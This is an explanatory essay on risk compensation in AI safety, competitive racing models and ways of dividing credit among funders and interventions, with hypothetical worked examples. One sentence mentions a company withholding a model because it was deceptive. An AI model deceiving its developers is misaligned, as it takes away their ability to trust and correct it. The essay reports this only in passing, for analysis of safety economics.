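Developers may respond to safety work by taking more risk, even if they don't cut their safety budgets. Economists call this risk compensation. In the classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, works through the case of a single AI laboratory. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. In the main example,

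chance of survival = e^(−C/S).

The laboratory values the outcome at C + k if humanity survives and at zero if it does not, so k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, provided S is greater than k. If k is zero, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, which is more typical according to the post, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. Extra safety work raises that chance only if k is negative, meaning the laboratory considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

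Aviation shows how this result can arise. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Safety work made people willing to take a risk they had previously avoided. But flying then became much safer, because there is a limit to how much airlines can gain from flying recklessly.

That limit matters just as much in the model. The table shows the effect of doubling S from 2 to 4 when k is 1, with and without a legal cap on capability.

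| Hypothetical policy | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safety work, no cap | 1 | 61% |
| Existing safety work, cap at 1 | 1 | 61% |
| Double the safety work, no cap | 3 | 47% |
| Double the safety work, cap at 1 | 1 | 78% |

The cap has no effect alone because the laboratory would have stopped at that level anyway. Doubling the safety work without a cap lowers the chance of survival. Together they raise it by 17 points, with an interaction term of about +31. An evaluator who measured only the cap's separate effect would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

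Compensation this large can happen only if safety concerns are making the laboratory deploy far less than it otherwise would. One commenter objected that AI companies were showing little such restraint, in which case safety work would be straightforwardly good. The post's author largely agreed but expected companies to show more restraint in the future, and they now seem to be doing so. OpenAI has withheld a model over safety, and Reuters reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have all backed slower development of frontier models. A company that withholds a model because it is deceptive has an obvious reason to release a similar model once somebody fixes the deception.

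Outside AI, studies of NASCAR drivers found strong compensation, while many studies of other activities found little or none. According to the post, the offset is likely to be partial in most cases, partly because people take time to respond and the risk is lower in the meantime. It recommends improving the safety of systems that developers would deploy anyway, rather than doing work that mainly makes more dangerous systems acceptable.

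### When competition uses up the gain

Competition can strengthen risk compensation, because a company that turns a safety gain into extra performance may overtake its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A breakthrough lets every developer reach its current performance with less risk, or higher performance at the old level of risk. Competition can push developers to increase performance until the whole safety gain is lost.

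The gain remains if developers are already at a performance boundary, where further performance would be prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already taking nearly all the risk they can. Among more cautious developers, small improvements may have no effect, and only a large one is certain to help. A breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions this requires too restrictive to be likely in practice.

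Two improvements can therefore be complements even if competition would cancel the benefit of either one alone. Suppose neither would reduce risk separately, but together they bring developers to the boundary and reduce risk by 4 points. The interaction term is then +4. A funder who tested the first improvement, saw no reduction in risk and stopped there would miss the whole benefit.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, do not model a safety breakthrough, but they show what makes racing states give up safety. Each of two states chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and whatever it chooses comes off its performance. In the basic model only the winner deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus its safety level. If the better performer always wins and both states know each other's abilities, the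 leader's safety level is

Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in ability and η is enmity, the loss a state suffers when its rival wins without a disaster. With a lead of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50%. Reducing enmity to 0.6 cuts it to 25%, and a lead of 0.9 would eliminate it even at the original level of enmity.

Risk is usually higher when small leads are more decisive, because cutting corners then adds more to the chance of winning. It also rises when the loser's safety choices affect the outcome, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Competition is probably most likely to erase a safety gain under these conditions. More competitors may also increase the risk. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm devotes a smaller share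 of its resources to safety as more firms enter.

Some races create much less pressure. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may drastically reduce safety to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are highly decisive. In that situation, inspections that reveal how close two AI programmes are could increase the risk if there is no agreement to slow down, but such an agreement might be impossible to enforce without them.

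These models are all theoretical, and none estimates how much of a real AI safety gain competition would offset. They are most useful for identifying which other conditions, such as a cap on capability or lower enmity, would preserve the gain.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may be dangerous even if they work. They compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so with it she would fall to her death instead of breaking a few bones.

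Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (A footnote suggests defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

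The conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make later failures more dangerous.

An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. They raise the same three doubts about mitigation, the strategy of accepting that failures will happen and trying to limit the damage.

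The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that we should look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously still save it. They accept this but question whether AI is similar, since an early disaster might prevent a later one. They add that if AI seems safe it may attract more funding, a form of risk compensation that would bring the final catastrophe forward.

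A small example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of harm and a failure next year would do 10. The chance of a failure this year is 50% with weak safety and 10% with strong safety.

| Hypothetical assumptions | Expected harm, weak safety | Expected harm, strong safety |
|---|---|---|
| An early failure ends development; otherwise failure next year is certain | 5.5 | 9.1 |
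| An early failure ends development; otherwise next year's chance of failure is the same as this year's | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| An early failure changes nothing; failure next year is certain | 10.5 | 10.1 |

Weak safety is better only in the top row, where the argument's assumptions hold, but it would also be better under much weaker assumptions. If an early failure ends development, weak safety is better whenever the chance of failure next year is above 10% and safety work can't reduce it. If failure next year is certain, weak safety is better whenever an early failure has more than a 10% chance of ending development. Both thresholds are 10% because the later failure is ten times as bad as the early one.

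The argument therefore depends less on failure being certain than on two other claims: that today's safety work won't help with tomorrow's more powerful systems, and that early failures make later ones less likely. The evidence for the second claim is thin. A developer keeps its models and knowledge after an accident, unlike a climber who falls back to the ground. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident, but it still expects its future models to be more capable than the one it shelved. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to hope that one bad failure would permanently end the pursuit of more powerful AI, though they admit they have no decisive argument against that hope.

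The other claim probably holds for only some safety work. A filter that blocks one model's known harmful behaviors may not work on its successor, while a better way of detecting deception might work on both. Cappelen and colleagues allow for something similar when they imagine fixing handles to the cliff. Handles let the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so they may be worth installing even if she is certain to slip.

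## Why separate claims of impact do not add up, and how credit can be shared

Two groups can agree on how their interventions interact and still disagree about how much each has achieved. Suppose one group closes the hypothetical 30% loss-of-control route and the other closes the 20% pathogen route, together removing a total risk of 44%. If each group reports how much risk would return without its work, they claim 30 and 20 percentage points, which sum to 50. If each reports how much risk it would have removed by itself, they claim 24 and 14, which sum to 38. All four figures are correct, but neither pair sums to the 44 points that the groups removed together.

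### First-in and last-in claims

The claims of 24 and 14 are first-in contributions, meaning what each intervention adds when no other is in place. The claims of 30 and 20 are last-in contributions. Let a and b be the first-in contributions of A and B, and let I be their interaction term, so that the joint reduction is a + b + I. Taking A away leaves b, so A's last-in contribution is a + I. By the same reasoning B's is b + I. Therefore

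sum of first-in contributions = total − I

sum of last-in contributions = total + I.

If A and B are complements, I is positive, so the last-in claims add up to more than the total and the first-in claims add up to less. If they are substitutes, the reverse is true. The second row of the table uses the two layered measures that cut a 20% risk to 12% or 14% on their own and to 8.4% together.

| Hypothetical pair | First-in claims (points) | Last-in claims (points) | True total (points) |
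|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes (complements) | 24 + 14 = 38 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 44 |
| Two layers (substitutes) | 8 + 6 = 14 | 5.6 + 3.6 = 9.2 | 11.6 |

The result extends to any number of interventions. If they are put in place one at a time, in any order, the amounts they add sum to the total, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose every intervention is worth at least as much when more of the others are in place. Then each amount is at least that intervention's first-in contribution and at most its last-in contribution, so the total lies between the sums of those contributions. The bounds swap if every intervention is worth at most as much when more of the others are in place. For example, with three layers that each fail half the time, halving every failure rate lowers the chance that all three fail by 10.9 percentage points, while the first-in claims sum to 18.75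 and the last-in claims to 4.7.

A portfolio that mixes complements and substitutes has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with two layers on each of two routes, halving all four failure rates removes 31.9 points. As with substitutes, the first-in claims sum to more than that (38) and the last-in claims to less (23.5).

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide a disease among its causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to separate exposures may sum to more than 100%. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, instead calculate how much disease disappears as they remove risk factors one after another. These amounts sum to the joint effect whatever the order, but the amount for each factor depends on when it is removed. One reason is that removing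 one risk factor can change another. A better diet may lower blood pressure, so a blood pressure drug would then prevent less disease. Similarly, a treaty that slows an AI race might lead companies to test more, so a testing law would then achieve less.

### Parfit's rescuers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected the "share-of-the-total view", which credits each member of a group with an equal share of the benefit they produce together.

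In one of his cases, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four others will do this whether or not you join them, and you could instead save ten other people by yourself. If you join the four, your share is 20 lives. On this view, you should therefore join them, and ten people die needlessly. We can repair the view by subtracting what you take from the others' shares. Your arrival cuts each of their four shares from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20 that cancels your own share, so you add nothing.

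In another case there is no fifth person, all four rescuers are necessary, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred miners is only 25 lives, so the view tells you to leave, although fifty more people would die than if you stayed. This time the view can be repaired by also crediting you with the 75 lives that you enable the others to count as theirs. You and each of your companions then count all hundred lives. Parfit sees no objection to this, because each of you does save a hundred people with the others' help. The repaired view is now a much simpler rule, which is to do whatever leads to the most lives being saved.

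This rule assigns each rescuer a number called a last-in contribution. The four claims sum to 400 lives because the rescuers are complements. If five people stand on a platform that needs only four, the claims sum to zero, because the miners would still survive if any one of them stepped off.

Parfit argued that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together help or harm people. He therefore did not conclude that the five had done nothing, or that two people who fire fatal shots at the same moment are innocent because either shot would have been enough. He added that someone who has made the best choice given what others are doing should also ask whether the group could do better and, if possible, persuade it to.

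### True claims and a false total

In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) raised the problem of double counting among effective altruism charities. The post begins with an example from the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from different diseases and counted some deaths two or three times. A staff member found that the estimates for four diseases in one poor country added up to more than the total number of deaths there.

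Savoie feared that charities were doing the same with donations. Someone might learn about effective altruism from one organisation, sign pledges with two more, and then give $1,000 on the advice of a fourth. If each organisation spent $500 on reaching this donor, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie recommended that charities publish their methods, agree on common ones and, ideally, let independent evaluators do the counting.

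A reply, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, appeared on the EA Forum the next day. Its example was a donor, a pledge organisation and a charity evaluator who are all indispensable to a gift of $1 million. Each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, and so does the group. It argued that this is not a paradox. We find the donor's impact by comparing the actual world with one in which only the donor is missing, and the group's impact by comparing it with one in which all three are missing. The sum of the individual impacts, $3 million, does not correspond to any comparison, so it is a mistake to add them.

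The reply seems right about the logic, but it doesn't remove the practical danger. If three of Savoie's organisations have already spent their $500, another $500 from the fourth does bring in $1,000. But if none has spent anything, a funder who relies on all four ratios and pays for everything will lose $1,000. Savoie's figures also assume that every organisation is indispensable. A donor who never met one pledge organisation might have found another. The true counterfactual claims would then be smaller, and could even sum to less than the donation.

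### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is the average of what a participant adds over every possible order of joining, and the resulting shares always sum to the total. With two routes, there are only two orders. Closing the loss-of-control route adds 24 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so the group responsible receives 27. The pathogen group receives the average of 14 and 20, which is 17, and the two shares sum to 44. When there are only two participants, each receives what it adds when it comes first plus half of the interaction term.

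For n participants, the share of participant i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is what S would achieve without anyone else. The factorial term is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the three layers, an improvement adds 6.25 points if it comes first, about 3.1 if second and about 1.6 if third. Each position is equally likely, so each improvement's share is the average of these, about 3.6 points, or a third of the total.

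Four properties together single out this rule:

- The shares sum to what everyone achieves together.
- Two participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A participant who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If we treat two independent projects as one, each participant's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Epidemiologists arrived at the same average for risk factors. Ferguson and colleagues credit Eide and Gefeller with introducing it in 1995 as the "average attributable fraction".

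### Alice and Bob

In *Shapley values* (2019), Sempere argued that people trying to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. One reason given is that counterfactual reasoning can leave nobody responsible for an outcome. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Likewise, if ten people independently copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it publicly, and the first release does all the damage, none of them has any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

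In the main example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund Q and R, each has an impact of 10. If each donor chooses the plan that gives them the larger counterfactual impact, they will fund P and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each with P and 10 each with Q and R, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

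It helps to write out the total value of every combination, assuming that P produces nothing if it is only half funded.

| Total value (hypothetical) | Bob funds P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds P** | 15 | 10 |
| **Alice funds Q** | 10 | 20 |

Alice does best to fund P if she expects Bob to fund P, and Q if she expects him to fund R. Counterfactual reasoning leads them to the worse plan only if each expects the other to follow it, and they could change those expectations by talking. For problems like this, Parfit recommended asking what the group could do. The example still shows that comparing personal counterfactual claims is a poor way to choose between joint plans.

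*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends counterfactual reasoning with an example in which four rescuers can save a hundred people together or fifty each by working alone. If the others would leave the joint mission when you do, leaving saves 200 people. If they wouldn't join anyway, the mission will fail, so you should leave. You should join only if the others will all join whatever you do, because joining then saves a hundred people and leaving saves fifty. This advice is correct for anyone who knows what the others will do, but it is less helpful when all four are still waiting to find out.

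### When other people have already decided

Toby Ord objected to Sempere's proposal with a small change to the example. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can complete P and create 15 units of value, or fund Q and create 10. Her share of P's value is 7.5 units, so if she simply applies the Shapley value, she will fund Q and create 5 fewer units than she could have.

Sempere (2020) quotes this objection in *Shapley Values II*, along with Ord's suggested remedy, which is to treat choices others already made as part of the environment and share value only among people whose decisions are still "live". Alice is then the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15. Sempere worries that this lets Bob manipulate her. If Alice always completes half-funded projects, Bob can commit to his favourite charity early and rely on her to pay the rest.

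For a single grant, Ord's answer seems clearly better, since refusing to complete P won't get Bob's money back. But Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, argues that large funders adjust to one another year after year, so a decision that looks settled may still change. A policy of always filling gaps could then affect how many gaps other funders leave.

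Careless use of the Shapley value also causes some of the trouble. Sempere points out that it gives the right answers in Parfit's two rescue cases if the calculation includes what you could do alone. In the case with a spare rescuer, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you leave to save the ten and 26 if you stay. In the case where all four are necessary, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you leave. Parfit's examples therefore refute equal sharing, but not every use of the Shapley value.

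### Three teams with the same goal

Manheim's argument for the Shapley value uses Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of producing a vaccine, and only one vaccine is needed. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. The three last-in claims therefore add up to 37.5% of a vaccine's value, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each team judges its expected impact by the 12.5% figure, all three may decide not to start.

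Last-in claims do have that weakness, but dividing the value by the Shapley rule does not solve it. A commenter on Manheim's post considered a vaccine worth 8 units and projects that cost 2 units each. The table also includes a vaccine worth 6 units, three times the cost of a project.

| Hypothetical figures, with a cost of 2 per project | Vaccine worth 8 | Vaccine worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of one project | 2 | 1 |
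| Net value of two projects | 2 | 0.5 |
| Net value of three projects | 1 | −0.75 |
| Last-in benefit of each of three projects | 1 | 0.75 |
| Shapley share of the benefit of three projects | 2.33 | 1.75 |

If the vaccine is worth 8, each team's Shapley share exceeds its cost, so all three go ahead, although one or two projects would be better. If it is worth 6, each share is below the cost and no team starts, although one project would be worthwhile. Teams using last-in claims would not start in either case, while teams using first-in claims (4 when the vaccine is worth 8, and 3 when it is worth 6) would all start in both.

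Dividing the credit equally cannot fix this. Identical teams that separately apply the same fixed rule will all start or all stay out, but the best plan may be for exactly one to start. The teams need to agree on which one will start, or a funder has to choose. The same applies to AI laboratories deciding whether to pursue the same safety technique.

### Who counts as a participant

Shapley shares also depend on how we divide the world into participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people for $60 million, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the number by 500,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is half of the increase, or 250,000 people. If we instead count the government as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though everyone does the same things as before.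 The charity's cost per vaccination credited to it then rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

This gives organisations a reason to split up. In the earlier hypothetical example, a safety technique removes 8 points of risk and needs a foundation, a laboratory and a regulator, so each receives about 2.7 points of credit. If the laboratory lists its research and engineering teams separately, and both are necessary, the two teams receive 4 points between them, while the foundation and the regulator drop to 2 each.

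The shares also do not reward effort. Sempere compares someone who only tells Anna about a worthwhile project, which she pays for and carries out alone, with someone who contributes half the money and half the work. If Anna needed each of them equally, both receive the same credit. Whether that is fair depends on what the credit is for, but a funder who paid people according to these shares might attract many who specialise in telling others about projects.

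### What each group would have achieved

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires estimating what every possible group of participants would achieve. Ten participants can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. Ferguson and colleagues reduce the computation by randomly sampling the orders in which participants could join, and suggest using at least 1,000 orders. Sampling doesn't help if nobody knows what a regulator would have accomplished without the laboratory.

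Credit can be hard to divide even between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation supplies bednets, and Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine, sometimes in the same regions. Suppose each measure cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 75%, whether or not the child has the other. A child with both has 6.25% of the original risk, so the measures together remove 93.75%. If each charity claims what its measure would achieve alone (its first-in claim), the claims sum to 150% of the original risk. If each claims only what its measure adds to the other (its last-in claim), they sum to 37.5%. The Shapley value credits each charity with about 46.9%.

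That calculation assumes every child gets both. Suppose instead that half the children get nets, which cut their risk by 30%, and half get medicine, which cuts it by 80%. The medicine alone would lower the average risk by 40%.

| Hypothetical distribution | Joint reduction in average risk | Added by nets once the medicine is in place | Shapley share of nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child gets both | 55% | 15 points | 15 points |
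| Nets and medicine reach children independently | 49% | 9 points | 12 points |
| The same children get both | 43% | 3 points | 9 points |

The charities would record the same number of nets and doses in all three cases. To work out the joint effect, or divide it fairly, they need to know which children received what. Parents who get one form of protection for their children may be more likely to get the other, while health workers with limited supplies may try to avoid giving both to the same child. An AI developer has the same problem if it knows how many users each of two safeguards covers, but not how many users have both.

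### Benefits that come in jumps

Charity evaluators often estimate the effect of the next dollar from the effects of earlier ones. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) calls this "myopic marginalism" and argues that it fails when benefits increase in jumps.

They give the example of a farmer who needs to move a lump of hardened magma too heavy for one person. The first worker achieves nothing alone, and a farmer who expected the second to be equally useless would never hire anyone, although two workers could move the lump. The Shapley value solves this problem by giving each worker half of the credit, but only because the farmer knows that the job takes two workers.

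Côté and Steuwer are more concerned with harmful customs such as female genital mutilation. As long as men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, a family that abandons the custom alone puts its daughter at a disadvantage. Once enough families have stopped, the disadvantage disappears and the rest can stop too. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation. A campaign might therefore show no benefit until persuading one more family makes the whole custom collapse. Nobody knows beforehand how many families are enough, so nobody can say what each possible group of campaigners or donors would achieve, which means the Shapley value can't be calculated either.

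Evaluators can still handle some jumps in impact. A water treatment plant is useless until it is fully paid for, but engineers can estimate what it will cost. Jumps are hardest to handle when the threshold is unknown, and past cases may be too few or too different to reveal it.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that existing methods cannot reliably compare charities that provide nets or medicine with charities that try to change institutions and customs. If a method would miss a programme's benefits even if they were large, its failure to detect them is little reason to think they are small. Côté and Steuwer therefore think it is permissible to support either kind of charity. Evaluators can still reject badly run organisations and favour those with important goals, a plausible plan and a record of meeting their own targets.

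A law on AI may have the same structure, since a campaign for it changes little until it has enough support. Each supporter's impact can sometimes be usefully estimated even when the threshold is unknown. Suppose a law would remove 5 points of risk and the number of supporters it needs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. Each supporter then has a 1% chance of being decisive, which is an average reduction of 0.05 points. Parfit used similar reasoning to argue that even a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election can justify voting, because the result affects so many people.

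This estimate's weakness is its assumption about the threshold. If the threshold could be anything up to 1,000, each supporter is worth only a tenth as much. Côté and Steuwer think such guesses are unlikely to be reliable, but they accept that even unreliable estimates may clearly favour some programmes over others. Their argument seems to give more reason to avoid precise rankings than to stop estimating altogether, especially when one campaign looks a hundred times as valuable as another.

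### Which question each measure answers

People who disagree about these measures are sometimes answering different questions. The philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether a donor who pays for a bednet deserves all the credit for saving a boy's life, when the boy's mother also chose to trust the aid workers and use the net. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* says Wenar made the mistake that Parfit exposed. A commenter replied that Wenar was asking how to assign credit, whereas Parfit's rule is for deciding what to do. The donor may still owe the mother some of the credit, even though the boy may well have died without the donation.

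With two interventions, the choice between first-in, last-in and Shapley figures affects the size of the claims but not their ranking, because switching measures changes both claims by the same amount. With three, the ranking can change. Suppose tests B and C detect exactly the same flaws, so either one alone removes 8 points of risk and adding the other removes no more. Intervention A is unrelated and always removes 5 points.

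| Hypothetical measure (points) | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in contribution | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| Last-in contribution | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

If nobody else will pay for A, B or C, a funder who can pay for only one should choose B or C. Ranking them by Shapley value would wrongly put A first. If somebody else is certain to pay for B, the funder should choose A, since C would add nothing. The next decision should depend on how much an intervention adds given what others will do, including how they will respond to the funder's choice. That amount can equal the first-in figure, the last-in figure or something between them.

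If all three interventions go ahead, together they remove 13 points. Anyone can calculate that total without dividing the credit, by comparing the risk with all three and with none. The Shapley value becomes useful if a funder has promised a fixed prize for the 13 points and must divide it among the three teams. Paying each team for its first-in contribution would cost 21 points' worth of prize money. Paying for last-in contributions would leave the makers of B and C with nothing, so each might reasonably wait for the other to build the test.

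## How several funders count the same result

A grant can change how other funders spend their money. It may draw them into a project (leverage), or it may pay for something they would have funded anyway (displacement, which charity evaluators often call "funging"). Either way, two funders can report the same result.

### Leverage

GiveWell, an evaluator that recommends charities to donors, works through an invented example in *Revisiting leverage* (2018). A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 on distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

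GiveWell has used three methods to calculate the charity's cost per life saved:

- In 2011 it counted everyone's costs, which gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs. The government's alternative was half as cost-effective as the pills, so only half of its spending counts. This gives $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 per life.
- Since late 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the lives that the government would otherwise have saved. This gives $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 per life.

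The three methods diverge in different directions as the government's alternative gets better or worse.

| Lives the government would otherwise have saved (hypothetical) | Count all costs | Discount the government's costs | Subtract the lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 250 | $10 | $7.50 | $6.67 |
| 500 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 750 | $10 | $12.50 | $20 |

Leverage makes the charity look better only if the government would otherwise have spent its money on something worse than the pills. In the bottom row, the charity draws that money away from something better. Only the last method measures what the charity's $5,000 changed, which is why GiveWell adopted it.

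The government could use the same method. Suppose the charity's $5,000 would also have saved 250 lives elsewhere. The charity and the government can then each claim 750 lives, or 1,500 in total, although the pills saved only 1,000. Each reports a cost of $6.67 per life, but together they paid $10 per life. The 500 extra lives claimed are the interaction term, because the two budgets would have saved 500 lives separately and saved 1,000 together.

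Although the claims don't sum to the number of lives saved, they lead to the right decision. The charity should buy the pills if 750 is more than the 250 lives it could save elsewhere, which is the same as comparing 1,000 with the 500 lives that both alternatives would save. It would be a mistake for the charity to claim all 1,000 lives for its own $5,000. If the pills saved only 400 lives, a charity and a government that both counted this way would each choose them over an alternative that saves 250, and together they would save 400 people instead of 500.

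The choice of method greatly changed how cost-effective real charities looked. Compared with counting all costs, GiveWell's third method made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats children for parasitic worms, look twice as cost-effective. Governments and drug companies pay about 60% of the costs of the programmes SCI supports, and GiveWell expected that they would otherwise have spent most of that money less effectively. The Against Malaria Foundation looked 20% less cost-effective, because other funders had paid for some of the bednet distributions that the foundation considered but did not fund. These adjustments rest on guesses about what governments would have done, and GiveWell had counted all costs in 2011 partly because doing so left less room for error and manipulation.

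### Displacement

The cost of displacement depends on what happens to the money it frees. Let V be the value of a project, q the chance that another funder would have paid for it, and W the value of whatever that funder does with its money instead. The expected impact of paying for the project is then

(1 − q)V + qW.

If V is 100, q is 0.6 and W is 70 (all hypothetical), the impact is 40 + 42 = 82. Ignoring displacement would give 100, and treating the displaced money as wasted would give 40. If the other funder's next project is as good as this one, displacement does not reduce the impact.

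W can also be negative, for example if a company cuts its own safety budget and spends the savings on capabilities.

The freed money may also displace another funder. Suppose the second funder moves to a project worth 70 that a third funder had a 50% chance of supporting, and the third funder's next choice is worth 40. W is then 55, and the first funder's impact falls to 73. An evaluator who looks only one step ahead will usually overstate the impact, because later projects in the chain tend to be worse.

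By 2024, GiveWell was estimating q and W separately for different places. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives estimates for funding Malaria Consortium's preventive medicine. GiveWell put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, would provide the funding if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. It estimated that the Global Fund's money would do about 14% as much good if spent elsewhere. If we apply that figure to both funders and set V at 100, a grant is worth about 83 in Sokoto and 44 in Togo.

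Displacement alone would therefore make the Togo grant about half as valuable. GiveWell's full estimates are further apart, at around 30 and 11 times the value of giving the same money as cash, so other differences between the two places matter too.

GiveWell's researchers estimate these chances by talking to officials, other funders and experts. When a reader asked why they had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%, a member of staff replied that the estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere, and hopes to do so more often. The guesses substantially affect a grant's estimated value. If the chance in Togo were 50% instead of 65%, the grant would be worth 57 instead of 44.

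### Treating all funders as one

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a way to avoid estimating q for each project. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) models all funders who want to do the most good per dollar as one community with a shared budget. The community pays for the best opportunities first, and the best one still unfunded sets its bar. If an outsider pays for something above the bar, the community spends the money it saves on the project at the bar. The outsider's gift is then worth no more than that project, however good the charity that received it. In the displacement formula, q is 1 and W is the bar.

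Flynn-Do gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and a benefactor who will provide whatever it lacks. If someone else gives the charity $50, it still ends up with $100, so the effect of the gift depends entirely on what the benefactor does with the $50 they no longer need to give.

Founders Pledge uses this model to assess organisations that raise money for other charities. Since extra money is worth at most the bar, the main question is how much each organisation raises per dollar it spends. In Flynn-Do's example, an organisation spends $10 to raise $100, a ratio of 10. The ratio falls to about 4.2 after allowing for what its staff could have earned and donated in other jobs, and to about 2.4 after allowing for the quality of the charities that received the money.

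Two fundraising organisations may approach the same donors. If either alone would have persuaded them to give, Flynn-Do credits all the donations to whichever reached them first. This avoids double counting, but it doesn't show which organisation to keep. Suppose each could raise the same $100,000, but the one that reached the donors first costs $20,000 a year and the other costs $10,000. The community should fund only the cheaper one, even though the other gets all the credit.

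The model works less well when funders disagree, and Flynn-Do concedes that in reality there is no single bar. A project needs to appeal to only one funder. Some gifts also attract further money, for example when a large funder doesn't want to provide a charity's whole budget.

Another simplification is to assume that money from outside the community would otherwise have done almost no good. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* (abrahamrowe, 2025) shows the problem with this. Persuading a foundation to move $1 million from a use worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 does only as much good as moving $1 million from a worthless use to one worth 10. An adviser who claimed credit for all 105 units per dollar would mostly be counting good that the foundation would have done anyway.

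### Dividing donations between fundraisers

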